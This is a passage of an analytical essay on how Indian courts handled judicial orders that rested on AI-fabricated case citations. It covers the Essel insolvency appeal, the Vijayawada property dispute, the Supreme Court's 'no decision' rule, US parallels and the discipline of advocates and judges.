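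Divan began by telling the justices that the rulings cited in paragraph 12 of the NCLAT's order were fake, and that even where a citation was accurate, the quoted passage could not be found in the law reports. If she had said only that the cases did not exist, the bank could have produced Everest Kento and Canara Bank and cast doubt on the whole objection.

The bank, represented by Sumesh Dhawan, answered Singh on the merits and did not defend the cited rulings. It relied on the affidavit to show that its lawyers had not supplied them. This was sensible, since the bank had a reasonable case on the guarantee and nothing to gain by defending rulings it said it had never cited.

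Although the justices could have treated the point as undisputed, they checked all six citations and printed the result for each. Their check confirmed both parts of Divan's objection, twenty-two months after the NCLT issued its order. It also gave Singh a ground that did not depend on whether Essel owed the money, a question on which two tribunals had rejected her arguments. Divan argued the merits only briefly.

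## The earlier property case and the responsibility of judges

Justices Narasimha and Aradhe opened their July judgment with the words "This is yet again a case". Four months earlier, they had taken up a property dispute from Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, in which a trial judge had cited four rulings that do not exist. The judge admitted that an AI tool had supplied them, so the property case bears more directly on judges' responsibility than the insolvency case does.

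### The survey report and the four false rulings

Sure Mallikarjuna Rao and another plaintiff sued in 2019 for a permanent injunction, a lasting court order that forbids someone to do something. One of the defendants had bought land under a 1989 deed, and the court needed to know whether the disputed plot was part of that land. In December 2024 the Andhra Pradesh High Court told the trial court to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property for a court and reports back. The commissioner was supposed to work with a local government surveyor.

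After the commissioner reported in July 2025, the defendants, Gummadi Usha Rani and one other, asked the trial judge to strike out the report. They said the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used the surveyor. The judge refused on 19 August 2025. According to Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari's summary in the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025* (2026), she treated the report as one piece of evidence among others, found no concrete proof of collusion, and left the allegations for cross-examination at trial.

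The judge cited four authorities:

- Subramani v. M. Natarajan, (2013) 14 SCC 95
- Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy, (1071) 2 SCC 68
- Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha, (2006) 5 SCC 551
- Gajanan v. Ramdas, (2015) 6 SCC 223

The year in the second reference is presumably a slip for 1971, since the year given is nearly nine centuries before India had a Supreme Court. The error still shows how little attention anyone paid to the citations before the judge signed the order.

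The defendants went to the High Court, where their lawyer, M. Venkata Siva Teja, said that neither the references nor the parties' names led to any such rulings. On 26 September 2025, less than six weeks after the order, Tilhari asked the trial judge for an explanation.

She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed the cases it displayed were genuine and relevant, and had cited them in her order. After the High Court asked, she searched the law journals and official databases and found none of the cases. She said she had not meant to mislead anyone and would check citations against authoritative sources in future.

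### How the High Court dealt with the order

Tilhari resolved the question of the judge's conduct with three words, "Report is accepted." He then wrote at some length about the dangers of using AI for legal research, including the damage to judges whose names appear on fictitious opinions. The English and Indian examples he discussed all concerned litigants or lawyers who had cited false authorities to a court, so they offered little guidance on what to do about a judge.

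The defendants argued that an order resting on non-existent rulings must be set aside. Tilhari disagreed, reasoning that the "mere mentioning" of false citations was no ground for setting the order aside if the trial court had identified the correct principles of law and applied them correctly. The High Court would have reason to interfere if those principles were not the law of the land, or if reliance on the false rulings had led the judge to misapply them.

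An order could therefore stand despite its false authorities, as long as the legal principle and its application were both sound. This test is a little stricter than asking whether the right side won.

To apply the test, Tilhari looked for real law on the same point. The Code of Civil Procedure makes a commissioner's report evidence in the suit and lets the parties examine the commissioner in court. The Supreme Court had held in a real case, M.P. Rajya Tilhan Utpadak Sahakari Sangh v. Modi Transport Service, that such a report may help a court but does not bind it. The trial judge had said much the same. According to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won't Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*, Tilhari found no illegality in the order. He dismissed the petition on 21 January 2026.

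There are strong arguments for this. The order was preliminary, the defendants could still attack the report at trial, and the High Court was using its supervisory power under Article 227 of the Constitution, which is not meant for rehearing every point. Sending the application back would probably have produced the same order with better citations, which is roughly what happened at the second NCLT hearing in the insolvency case.

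But the approach works best when the law is settled and the answer is easy. In the insolvency case, Sinha's findings did not address Palogix, the real decision that Essel relied on. A higher court applying Tilhari's test to that order would have had to consider Palogix itself, giving Essel its first proper answer when the court's role was to review one already given. The approach also gives judges little reason to check citations in routine matters, because the order will stand even if the citations are false. In July the Supreme Court rejected the approach in substance, holding that a decision cannot stand if false material affected it, directly or indirectly.

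### The Supreme Court's order of February 2026

The defendants' petition, which reached Narasimha and Aradhe on 27 February 2026, involved invented cases cited by a judge. Telangana Today's *Supreme Court flags use of fake AI verdicts by trial court* (2026) reports that ten days earlier, a bench under Chief Justice Surya Kant had complained about lawyers filing petitions that cited invented cases such as "Mercy vs Mankind".

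In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), a two-justice bench of the Supreme Court of India said the case was of institutional concern because of how it was adjudicated, whatever the merits of the decision. The justices said that a decision based on fake judgments is not an error in decision-making but "would be a misconduct and legal consequence shall follow".

They issued notices asking the Attorney General, the Solicitor General and the Bar Council of India to respond, and appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to assist them. (Madhavi Divan, who argued Singh's appeal, is a different lawyer.) Until they decide the petition, the trial court may not proceed on the basis of the commissioner's report, but the rest of the suit can continue.

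The justices wrote that such a decision "would" amount to misconduct, but some reports softened the wording. SCC Online's *AI-made fake precedents surface in trial court order; Supreme Court issues notice* (2026) uses "may", and Lokmat Times uses "could". However, the justices made the statement at a first hearing, with no lawyer recorded for the other side, and said in the same paragraph that the issue needed more detailed examination. They did not mention the trial judge's explanation or that the High Court had accepted it.

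SCC Online's reference for this order is 2026 SCC OnLine SC 341. By coincidence, it differs only in the year from 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341, the reference that the NCLT's order attached to the wrong case name.

The next hearing with a detailed public account was on 5 May. Shrivastava (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, reported that the justices asked the Bar Council to set up a committee of experts but said they were not yet passing a formal order. They said that parties cannot rely on AI-generated material and apologise later. They also asked who is responsible when research on the judge's side produces the false citation. Shrivastava says a litigant had cited the four rulings, but the trial judge's own explanation contradicts this.

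The justices also blamed the problem on the lack of "sovereign" language models, meaning ones under India's control, and on tools that might be open-source. This is a weak explanation, because closed commercial models invent cases too. An Indian model trained on more Indian judgments might make fewer errors, though.

The Attorney General, R. Venkataramani, said he would consult the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology before giving his views, and the justices listed the case for 26 May. No final decision appears to have been published by early December 2026. The justices did not name the property case in their July judgment, so they neither withdrew nor confirmed what they had written in February.

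### "Misconduct" and "serious lapse"

In February, the Supreme Court of India described a trial court's use of false rulings as misconduct. In July, it instead used that word for an advocate who cites AI-generated judgments without verification, and called a judge's reliance on them "a serious lapse".

The result is odd given the bank's affidavit, the only account the justices described of where the six authorities came from. The justices used the harsher word for a profession that, according to the affidavit, had not caused the problem, and the milder word for the people who apparently had.

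The justices gave no reason for the change. One possible explanation is that misconduct is the statutory ground for disciplining advocates, so the word has an obvious legal use in a sentence about them. Another is that the justices were wary of condemning judges who had not been heard. The drafting may also simply have been loose. The sentence about judges begins with "Equally", which suggests that the justices thought the two failings similarly grave.

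The difference in wording has limited importance because neither case required the justices to decide whether to discipline a particular judge. An authority that does have to decide could treat both phrases as guidance, but would still have to establish what the judge did and knew. Even so, people do use such wording in charges and defences. A judge facing an inquiry would quote the July judgment, which is later and final, and would point out that the justices used the word "misconduct", but about somebody else.

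In the July judgment, the justices wrote that a prohibition is not enough and that "consequential action" must follow. They addressed "the responsibility of the bar" by directing the Bar Council to act, then turned to the facts of the appeal. They gave no matching direction about judges or tribunal members.

### What can happen to a judge or tribunal member

Article 235 of the Constitution gives each High Court control over the district courts and the courts below them, including the power to discipline trial judges. A High Court can ask a judge for an explanation, give a warning, record the matter in the judge's service file, or open a formal inquiry. Article 311 bars dismissal, removal or reduction in rank without an inquiry in which the judge is told the charges and given a reasonable chance to answer them.

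Tilhari accepted the Vijayawada judge's explanation while deciding a case. The High Court's administrative side normally handles discipline, so his acceptance would not necessarily prevent an inquiry there. No such inquiry appears to be on public record.

High Courts' administrative control also covers the tools that judges use. In November 2025 the Andhra Pradesh High Court introduced Adalat.AI, a platform for recording evidence and dictating orders, in the junior civil courts of four districts and let judges elsewhere in the state try it. A High Court that chooses the software can also set rules for how judges use it, and such rules are likely to prevent more false citations than punishing the occasional judge.

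Members of the NCLT are outside this system. Under Section 417 of the Companies Act 2013, the central government can, after consulting the Chief Justice of India, remove a member on grounds such as insolvency, conviction for an offence involving moral turpitude, or abuse of office. Removal for "proved misbehaviour or incapacity" requires an inquiry by a Supreme Court judge whom the Chief Justice nominates. The government can suspend the member in the meantime if the Chief Justice agrees.

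The choice of word could matter most here. "Misconduct" is close to "misbehaviour", while a "serious lapse" need not be either. Even so, it is hard to imagine a Supreme Court judge finding misbehaviour in a single carelessly researched order, unless the inquiry also found concealment or repeated carelessness.

Milder measures are more realistic. The NCLT's president can move members between benches, and the government can consider a poor record when a member seeks reappointment after a five-year term. The appellate members come under a different statute, the Tribunals Reforms Act 2021, parts of which the Supreme Court struck down in November 2025.

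There appears to be no public record of any action against the two NCLT members who made the August 2024 order or the three NCLAT members who upheld it, though a private warning would leave no such record. The second hearing had two new members, but this is not evidence of action against the earlier ones, because the justices did not ask for a different bench when they sent the application back to the NCLT, and bench membership changes routinely.

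The Judges (Protection) Act 1985 bars civil and criminal cases against judges for what they do in their judicial work, although the government and the higher courts can still take action against them. Essel's directors could therefore get the order cancelled, but they could not claim damages from the tribunal members who wrote it for the time they were without control of the company.

### Whether an honest mistake should lead to discipline

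Judges often make mistakes of law, and the ordinary remedy is an appeal. If a mistake could also end a judge's career, cautious judges would favour whichever side was more likely to complain, and senior judges could use discipline to influence how junior ones decide. The Supreme Court recognised this danger in Krishna Prasad Verma v. State of Bihar (2019), when it quashed disciplinary action against a judge who had granted bail without noticing a High Court order in the case file. It accepted that he might have been negligent but held that such negligence was not misconduct.

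Courts also have a practical need for full accounts from judges, to learn which tools produce false citations and how those citations get into orders. The source of the four rulings is known because the Vijayawada judge gave a full and embarrassing account of what she had done. A judge who expected to lose her post might have blamed a clerk or a lawyer.

The reply to the concern about judicial independence is that inventing a case, or copying an invented one, is a different failing from misreading the law. Competent judges can disagree about what a guarantee means, but not about whether a given judgment appears at (2019) 16 SCC 528. Disciplining a judge for failing to check a citation does not require anyone to second-guess the decision, so the threat to independence is small. The February declaration that a decision relying on invented cases is "not an error" is best read as drawing this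 distinction.

A judge's false citation is also more dangerous than an advocate's. An opposing lawyer can check an advocate's authorities before the judge relies on them, but the parties see the judge's own research only when the order is issued. It is hard to defend a rule that treats an advocate's false citation as misconduct and a judge's as a lapse when the judge has more power to do harm.

A judge's good faith should still matter. In Union of India v. K.K. Dhawan (1993), a case about a tax officer, the Supreme Court held that officials could be disciplined for recklessness in quasi-judicial work, but not for honest errors. Whether an unchecked citation is negligent or reckless depends largely on what the judge knew about the AI tool. A junior judge using such a tool for the first time in August 2025 had a fair claim to the benefit of the doubt. A judge who did the same thing after the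 publicity of February and July 2026 would have a much weaker claim.

On that view, the High Court was right to accept the trial judge's explanation, and a written warning would have been enough. Taking no further action is harder to justify in the tribunal's case, where there is no such explanation. Tilhari got the trial judge's explanation by asking for it. Narasimha and Aradhe could have asked the tribunal for one before they sent the case back, without accusing anybody of misconduct.

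## The ruling that a decision resting on fabricated cases is void

The justices used the insolvency appeal to announce a rule for every court and tribunal in India, though they could have ruled more narrowly. The NCLT had rejected several of Essel's objections by relying on cases that do not exist, which any appeal court would have treated as a serious defect.

### From hallucination to "no decision"

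The Supreme Court of India set out the rule in paragraphs 6, 7 and 17 of its judgment. As an argument, they run roughly like this:

1. AI tools sometimes answer a prompt with judgments that do not exist.
2. When someone uses that output as precedent, it contaminates the decision, and the harm is hard to see until it is done.
3. Any amount of such material in the decision-making process violates the "sanctity of adjudication".
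4. A decision that relies on it is therefore "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material bore on the result directly or indirectly. A higher court must set it aside even if only "an iota" got in.
5. The NCLT relied on such material, so its order and the appellate order upholding it must go.

The step from 3 to 4 is weak because it needs a further premise, that damage to the integrity of a hearing makes the resulting decision void. The justices neither argued for this premise nor cited an Indian case for it. Their only support is a footnote about an English case, Cork v. Smith (2026), in which the law firm Pinsent Masons gave the High Court a fabricated quotation from a statute. The High Court queried the quotation, so the case doesn't show what should happen when a judge relies on a fabricated one.

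The missing premise can be defended. Courts can impose their decisions on people because they decide according to law, and they give reasons so that the losing side can see why it lost and what to attack on appeal. If the reasons are fictional, the losing side has nothing to answer. This argument is persuasive for an order whose main reasons are invented, but much less so for an order with ten good reasons and one footnote citing a fabricated case.

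The justices were also inconsistent about how much false material makes a decision void. In paragraph 17 they condemned a decision "based on" such material, which suggests that it must have carried some weight, but in paragraph 7 an iota is enough. IndiaLaw's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Integrity, and The Rule Of Law*, a law firm's note, describes the rule as covering judgments "influenced by" fake precedents. TaxGuru's *SC Sets Aside Orders Based on AI-Generated Fake Citations*, by the chartered accountant Kartik Sharma, takes the wider view that such a decision has no legal existence however little the false material shaped it. Sharma's reading is closer to the wording of paragraph 7.

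### The comparison with methyl isocyanate

The justices compared fabricated precedents to a release of methyl isocyanate, calling them "invisible, insidious, and catastrophic by the time anyone notices". Most Indian readers would recognise the reference to Bhopal, where a pesticide plant leaked the gas overnight into the surrounding neighbourhoods in December 1984. The Wire's *Fake AI Cases Entered an NCLT Insolvency Order* notes that the leak killed thousands.

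The comparison to a poison gas is partly right. Nobody noticed the six false authorities for a long time, and they spread when the appellate tribunal copied the whole list into its own judgment. But the comparison also makes the iota rule look more obvious than it is. It seems natural to want no poison gas at all, whereas the harm from a false citation depends on what the judge used it for, and a reader with access to the law reports can detect it in minutes. The comparison is also extreme for a dispute over a bank guarantee in which a second hearing produced the same result.

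### Void, or merely liable to be set aside

The word "void" comes from legal reporters and does not appear in the judgment. Mittal (2026), in *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct*, used it in a headline on the day of the ruling, and SCC Online summarised such decisions as "void in law". It is a natural reading of "no decision", but Indian law treats a void order quite differently from a wrong one.

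A wrong order binds the parties until a higher court overturns it. In Ittyavira Mathai v. Varkey Varkey (1964), one side argued that a decree was void because the plaintiff had sued too late. The Supreme Court replied that a court with power over the subject and the parties can decide wrongly without exceeding that power, so the remedy was an appeal.

A void order is easier to challenge. In Kiran Singh v. Chaman Paswan (1954), the Supreme Court said that a decree from a court without jurisdiction is a nullity, and that the losing side can object on that ground whenever someone tries to enforce it. The NCLT plainly had jurisdiction over a lender's application against a company in its area, so this doctrine does not explain the July ruling.

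Fraud is a closer match. In S.P. Chengalvaraya Naidu v. Jagannath (1994), a man sued for a share of a property without disclosing that he had signed away his claim. The Supreme Court held, in wording very similar to that of the July 2026 ruling, that a judgment obtained by fraud on the court is a nullity. But fraud requires someone to deceive the court. The bank swore that its counsel had not cited the six authorities, and the justices did not find that anyone had intended to mislead the tribunal.

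The remaining possibility is an error of law, though an unusual one, because the tribunal followed a rule that nobody had made rather than misreading a real one.

Even a truly void order remains effective in practice until a court declares it invalid, and anyone who wants that declaration must ask for it within the time limit. The Supreme Court held this in State of Punjab v. Gurdev Singh (1991), where dismissed public employees had missed the deadline for suing and argued that a void dismissal could be challenged at any time.

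The justices' wording in July supports the same conclusion. They wrote that such decisions "are to be set aside", which makes little sense for an order that never existed. They also gave the remedy to an appellant who had used the ordinary route. The most workable reading is that a higher court must set aside an order that relies on a fabricated case when a party properly challenges it, and on that reading "void" is too strong. It would be reckless for a company's directors to ignore an admission order and lock out the resolution professional because they had found a false citation in it.

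The distinction also affects outsiders, because an interim resolution professional pays staff, signs contracts and collects money. All of those acts would be open to question if the appointment had never existed in law, but most are safe if the order was valid until a court cancelled it. The justices gave no directions about anything done under the 2024 admission, which is another sign that they did not mean "no decision" literally.

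### Whether the false material has to matter

Indian appeal courts do not normally cancel a decision over a flaw that made no difference. Section 99 of the Code of Civil Procedure forbids them to reverse a decree for an irregularity that affects neither the merits nor the court's jurisdiction. Under section 169 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence statute of 2023, a decision similarly stands despite wrongly admitted evidence if the remaining evidence justifies it. Both provisions show how far the iota rule departs from normal practice, although neither strictly governs this case, because the Code does not bind the NCLT and a precedent is not evidence.

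The closest ordinary precedent is State of Maharashtra v. Babulal Kriparam Takkamore (1967), in which a state government had given more than one reason for taking over a city corporation. The Supreme Court held that when some of the grounds for an administrative or quasi-judicial order turn out to be irrelevant or non-existent, the order stands only if the court is satisfied that the authority would have made it on the remaining grounds.

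The NCLT's order of August 2024 would probably have failed that test too. At least one finding rested only on a false passage. Sinha also never addressed Palogix, the real decision that Essel, the losing side, had cited, so it is hard to be satisfied that the tribunal would have decided the same way. The justices could therefore have reached the same result under the 1967 test, without a new rule.

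Dhirajlal Girdharilal v. Commissioner of Income Tax (1955) gives some support for a stricter approach. There, the Supreme Court held that when a tribunal relies on both relevant and irrelevant material, its finding cannot stand, because nobody can tell how far the irrelevant material affected it. This is the best precedent for the iota rule, but the justices unfortunately did not discuss it.

The reasoning in Dhirajlal only partly applies to fabricated cases, though, because Dhirajlal was about findings of fact. An appeal court that has not weighed the evidence cannot easily tell what a fact-finder would have concluded without the bad material. But it can decide for itself whether a legal proposition was correct by checking the statute and real cases. If a judge cites several real rulings and one invented one for the proposition that a guarantor is liable when the borrower defaults, the judge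 has not misled anyone about the law. The Andhra Pradesh High Court's approach in the property case, which let an order stand if its legal principles were sound, depends on this difference.

The strict rule has practical advantages. A higher court does not have to guess what a judge would have done without the fake case, and the losing party does not have to prove that it changed the outcome, which is nearly impossible from outside. An exception for harmless fabrications would also lead to an argument about harmlessness in every appeal. These are respectable reasons for setting aside any order in which a false authority supported a disputed point, but they do not justify voiding an order over an iota of fabrication.

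Another doctrine, *per incuriam* ("through carelessness"), helps Essel little. It applies when a court overlooked a binding statute or precedent. It mainly frees later courts from following the careless decision as precedent. In State of Uttar Pradesh v. Synthetics and Chemicals (1991), for example, the Supreme Court used it to explain why it need not follow part of an earlier ruling. The parties to a careless decision normally remain bound by it, and Essel needed relief from an order that bound it.

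### Clause 8 as a separate ground

The NCLAT had based its own reasoning on clause 8 of the guarantee. If that clause settled the dispute, the appellate order had a genuine ground that did not depend on the invented cases. The justices noted this reasoning and quoted the clause in a footnote, but did not discuss it further.

There was a decent argument for treating the NCLAT's order as independent. Under the doctrine of merger, which the Supreme Court explained in Kunhayammed v. State of Kerala (2000), when an appeal court confirms an order, that order is absorbed into the appellate order, and only the appellate order remains operative. From September 2025, the operative order was therefore the NCLAT's, in which the six cases appeared only in a description of what the lower tribunal had done.

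Two things count against it. Clause 8 does not mention demergers, so the clause may not have been enough by itself. And a sound appeal does not always cure a bad first hearing. In the disciplinary case Institute of Chartered Accountants v. L.K. Ratna (1986), the Supreme Court held that an accountant denied a proper hearing by the Institute did not have to settle for a fair appeal. By the same reasoning, Essel was entitled to have the NCLT decide the case on real law before anyone reviewed the decision.

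The justices did not say why they left clause 8 alone. Under their own rule, they did not need to consider it, because the NCLAT had reproduced the list of false cases and even an iota of such material was enough to void the order. Deciding whether clause 8 could save the order would also have required them to interpret the guarantee and the demerger scheme, after Singh's counsel had argued the merits only briefly. They preferred to express no opinion on the merits. That was cautious and fair to Essel, but the bank lost an order it might have been able to defend.

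### The relief and the second admission

The justices set aside both tribunals' orders and restored the bank's application under its original number. They suggested a fresh decision within two weeks, a period that would have ended on 16 July.

Until then, the parties had to maintain the status quo. This order partly replaced the moratorium, which was cancelled along with the admission. It gave weaker protection because it bound only the parties to the appeal, whereas a moratorium binds every creditor.

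The National Company Law Tribunal admitted the application again on 24 August 2026, 53 days after the judgment. The first admission was on 28 August 2024. The tribunal's new members considered a single issue, whether Essel was still liable under the 2013 guarantee. They first applied Section 128 of the Contract Act, which makes a guarantor liable to the same extent as the borrower unless the contract provides otherwise. They then read four clauses of the guarantee together and concluded that it was an independent obligation that lasted until the loan was repaid.

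Clause 8 was one of the four, and the members returned to it several times, even to counter the demerger argument. Their other reason against that argument, that the scheme did not mention the guarantee, was stronger.

The members' treatment of precedent was very different from Sinha's. Essel had cited three cases to argue that the 2017 letter released it, and the members explained what each had decided and why it did not help Essel. For example, they read Lata Construction v. Rameshchandra Ramniklal Shah to mean that a new contract replaces an old one only if the two cannot coexist, and they found that the letter and the guarantee could. Because Essel had supplied these cases, it could check whether the tribunal had described them correctly.

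The outcome was not much of a surprise. In January 2026, while Singh's appeal was pending in the Supreme Court, the NCLT had held in related proceedings that the demerger scheme had not transferred the guarantee to Pan India Infraprojects. The bank relied on that order at the second hearing.

In the August order, the members wrote that the Supreme Court had set aside the earlier orders and sent the case back, but they did not say why. The order does not mention AI or false citations, so it reads like a routine remand. Insolvency Tracker's report on the order, *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects*, does not mention them either.

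Nobody appears to have reported an appeal against it by early December 2026. The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code allows thirty days for an appeal to the NCLAT and up to fifteen more for good cause, so the deadline passed in October.

### What a strict rule costs

The bank had proved a debt and a default in 2024, and it said in an affidavit that it had nothing to do with the false citations, but it still lost its order. The Wire calls the affidavit part of an "awkward mismatch" in the record. Strict rules are usually defended because they give people a reason to be careful, and a winning party that knows its judgment could be set aside will check the cases its own lawyers cite. But it cannot control a judge's private research. The most it can do is read the order on the day it comes out, look up every case and report any problem at once, even though it won.

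The rule itself caused little delay. Singh had already appealed to the Supreme Court on other grounds, so most of the time between September 2025 and July 2026 would have passed anyway. The remand added the 53 days. Starting again would be far worse in a lawsuit with years of oral evidence, but the rule only requires the higher court to cancel the order. If the evidence is complete and only the legal reasoning is bad, an appeal court can often then decide the case itself, as Order 41, Rule 24 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows in civil appeals.

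A losing party can now run every citation in an old judgment through a database, quickly and cheaply, to look for one that fails. The iota rule gives them a reason to, because a single fabricated case might undo a long and otherwise careful judgment. Some failed citations will be slips, such as a wrong page number or a misspelt party, and the parties will argue over whether an error is a typing mistake or a fabrication. The justices did not say how to tell the difference. A sensible test would be whether the case and the passage can be found under any reference.

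The number of orders open to challenge on this ground is limited. Chatbots that write fluent legal citations have been widely available only since late 2022, so AI-fabricated cases should be rare in older judgments. Appeal deadlines rule out challenges to many of the later ones.

Those deadlines matter only if "no decision" is not taken literally. If an order resting on fabricated cases never existed, a debtor could argue that it is void years after it became final, when the creditor tries to collect. The decision in Gurdev Singh suggests that courts will resist this, as does the rule in the Code of Civil Procedure that a later change in the law by a higher court is not a ground for reviewing a judgment.

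A party might instead ask the NCLT to recall its own order. In Greater Noida Industrial Development Authority v. Prabhjit Singh Soni (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that the tribunal has this power but confined it to narrow grounds, such as lack of jurisdiction, failure to notify a party, or fraud on the court. A false citation from a judge's own research does not clearly fall under any of these. A party could argue from paragraph 7 that it belongs with them because the order is a nullity in each case, but the July judgment does not settle the point.

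Suppose a lawyer who expects to lose puts a fabricated ruling into a bundle of sixty authorities. If the judge cites it, the lawyer's client has a ground of appeal. Taken literally, the iota rule would let the client benefit, because it has no exception for the party responsible for the fabrication.

Courts would surely create an exception for a party that planted a fake case. Indian judges have long refused to let people profit from their own wrongs, so a client whose lawyer had supplied the case would have great difficulty getting relief on the ground that the judge had believed it. Proving that the case was planted would be harder, because an honest mistake looks the same on paper. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reported in October that the Court had complained of an "undesirable incident" in which a compilation submitted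 for the appellants allegedly contained non-existent judgments. Nothing suggests that anyone planted them deliberately, but the incident shows that false cases were still reaching the Supreme Court three months after the July ruling, so a judge who copies from a party's compilation still takes a risk.

### The weight of a two-judge ruling

Article 141 obliges every High Court and tribunal in India to follow the July judgment. Narasimha and Aradhe, however, sat as a bench of two, the usual number for ordinary appeals. In National Insurance Company v. Pranay Sethi (2017), five Supreme Court judges held that a bench cannot depart from an earlier ruling by a bench of the same size and must refer the question to a larger bench if it disagrees.

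This leaves the iota rule somewhat open to challenge. Read literally, it is hard to reconcile with Ittyavira Mathai on wrong decisions and with Takkamore on orders that have some bad grounds. The justices mentioned neither case, so a future litigant could argue that the rule is *per incuriam*. A High Court is unlikely to accept that argument against the Supreme Court, but another Supreme Court bench might.

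The Court also did not need the widest part of the rule to reach its result. The false authorities bore directly on the NCLT's findings, so the Court did not have to decide what should happen when the bearing is slight. A later bench could treat the iota sentence as a remark in passing and keep the narrower rule of paragraph 17, that a decision *based on* fabricated material cannot stand. That would be an improvement because it would let a sound judgment survive one stray false reference. The Court would still have cancelled the orders against Essel under the narrower rule.

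Early commentary has mostly repeated the rule instead of testing it. Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Sounds Alarm On Overdependence On AI*, an editorial published three days after the ruling, describes the cancellation as inevitable, which is about right for these two orders.

### Orders withdrawn or cancelled in the United States

American judges have had the same problem, and have dealt with it without declaring that such orders do not exist.

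On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later a defence lawyer told the court in a letter that his opinion contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, Neals explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that the court had released the draft before the usual checks.

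Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, had a similar problem that July with an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. After the state's lawyers pointed this out, Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that kept the law blocked. He later said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the original order.

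Both judges corrected the record within weeks, whereas the false authorities in the Essel case survived for 22 months. That speed explains most of the difference in harm, because a judge who still has the case can withdraw an order and replace it before anyone has acted on it for long. But Wingate's replacement order kept the same result, so the losing side had to trust that he had reconsidered the question and not just cleaned up the text. He also removed the first version from the public docket, which made it harder for others to compare the two. A remand to different members, as happened by chance in Essel's case, avoids that suspicion.

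The closest parallel to the Indian case is Shahid v. Esaam, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided on 30 June 2025. A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce because her husband had not properly notified her of it. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. She argued on appeal that this made the order "void on its face". The appeal judges vacated the order and sent her request back for a new hearing, much as the Supreme Court did for Essel. However, they did not set a general rule on the effect of a single false citation on an order.

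The appeal judges also said that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have drafted the order that cited the false cases. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order. Lynch then filed an appeal brief with eleven more citations that were either fabricated or irrelevant, and the appeal judges fined her $2,500.

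## Misconduct by advocates and the direction to the Bar Council of India

The Supreme Court left the discipline of advocates who cite fabricated cases to the Bar Council of India (BCI), because only the bar councils can suspend an advocate or remove one from the roll. Indian courts can order a lawyer to pay costs, just as the Georgia appeal judges could fine Diana Lynch.

### What paragraphs 7 to 9 require

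In paragraph 7 of the July judgment, the Supreme Court of India declared it misconduct for an advocate to cite AI-generated judgments without verifying them. The court held in paragraph 8 that this must have consequences, so in paragraph 9 it directed the Bar Council of India to form a committee on advocates who submit fake material as precedent, to prescribe a guiding principle to prevent this, and to lay down the disciplinary action for violations.

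The justices set no deadline, did not say who should sit on the committee, and did not ask the BCI to report back. They also disposed of the appeal in the same judgment, so no later hearing remains at which to ask about progress. Their oral request in the Vijayawada property case on 5 May was more demanding, though unlike the July direction it was not binding. According to Bar and Bench's *After trial judge cites AI-generated judgment*, they wanted outside experts on the committee and a report filed in court. The justices could still supervise the BCI more closely through the property case, where they have already asked it to respond.

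Paragraph 7 does not make entirely clear what counts as misconduct by an advocate. The justices presumably used "AI-generated" to mean precedents supplied by an AI tool, because a judgment that a model had made up could never be verified. On that reading, an advocate who copies a real case from a chatbot without looking it up also commits misconduct. But the better view is that there is no misconduct unless the case or passage is false, because the justices ended the paragraph by limiting their ruling to fake material presented as precedent, and paragraph 9 is also about fake material.

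The rule should not require proof that AI was involved. Even in the insolvency case, the AI origin of the six citations was an inference, and an advocate charged with misconduct could say that a false case came from a colleague's note or an old brief. The BCI could avoid this problem by making its rule cover any fabricated citation, whatever its source.

If, as the bank says, no advocate cited the six authorities, a rule for advocates would not have kept them out of the NCLT's order. But the bank's lawyers defended that order in the NCLAT for a year, apparently without looking up the cases in it. A duty to check the authorities in any order that an advocate asks an appeal court to uphold would probably have caught the problem in 2024.

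The direction also does not cover everyone who argues cases in the NCLT. Section 432 of the Companies Act lets a party appear through a chartered accountant, company secretary or cost accountant instead of an advocate. The BCI has no authority over these professions, which have their own disciplinary bodies.

### Discipline under the Advocates Act

Every practising advocate is on the roll of a State Bar Council, which handles discipline at first instance. Under the Advocates Act 1961, a case about a fabricated citation would go through these steps:

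1. Someone complains to the State Bar Council, or the council takes up the matter itself, for instance after reading a court's order.
2. If the council has reason to believe that the advocate is guilty of misconduct, it refers the case to a disciplinary committee of three. Two are council members and the third is an experienced advocate from outside the council.
3. The committee notifies the advocate and the state's Advocate General, and holds a hearing. It can summon witnesses and documents, as a civil court can.
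4. Under section 35, the committee can dismiss the complaint, reprimand the advocate, suspend the advocate for any period it thinks fit, or remove the advocate's name from the roll. A suspended advocate may not practise before any court or authority in India.
5. Anyone aggrieved by the result can appeal to the BCI within sixty days, and from there to the Supreme Court within another sixty.

The state committee has one year to finish. If it takes longer, section 36B transfers the case to the BCI.

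The BCI has limited disciplinary powers at first instance. Under Section 36, it can start a case only against an advocate who is on no state's roll. Its disciplinary committee can also take over a case already pending before a state committee. If a State Bar Council never opens a case, the BCI has nothing to take over, so any new norms will depend on the state councils for enforcement.

Disciplinary cases will also depend on who complains. In Bar Council of Maharashtra and Goa v. Rajiv Nareshchandra Narula (2025), the Supreme Court quashed a disciplinary case and held that a complainant must ordinarily have had a professional relationship with the advocate, according to Supreme Today's *SC Sets Bright Line*. This protects lawyers from complaints by their clients' angry opponents. But it is often the opponent who discovers a fabricated case, and the client may never hear of it. The word "ordinarily"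 allows exceptions, and a State Bar Council can act without a complaint. The simplest solution is for the court that received the false citation to send its order to the council.

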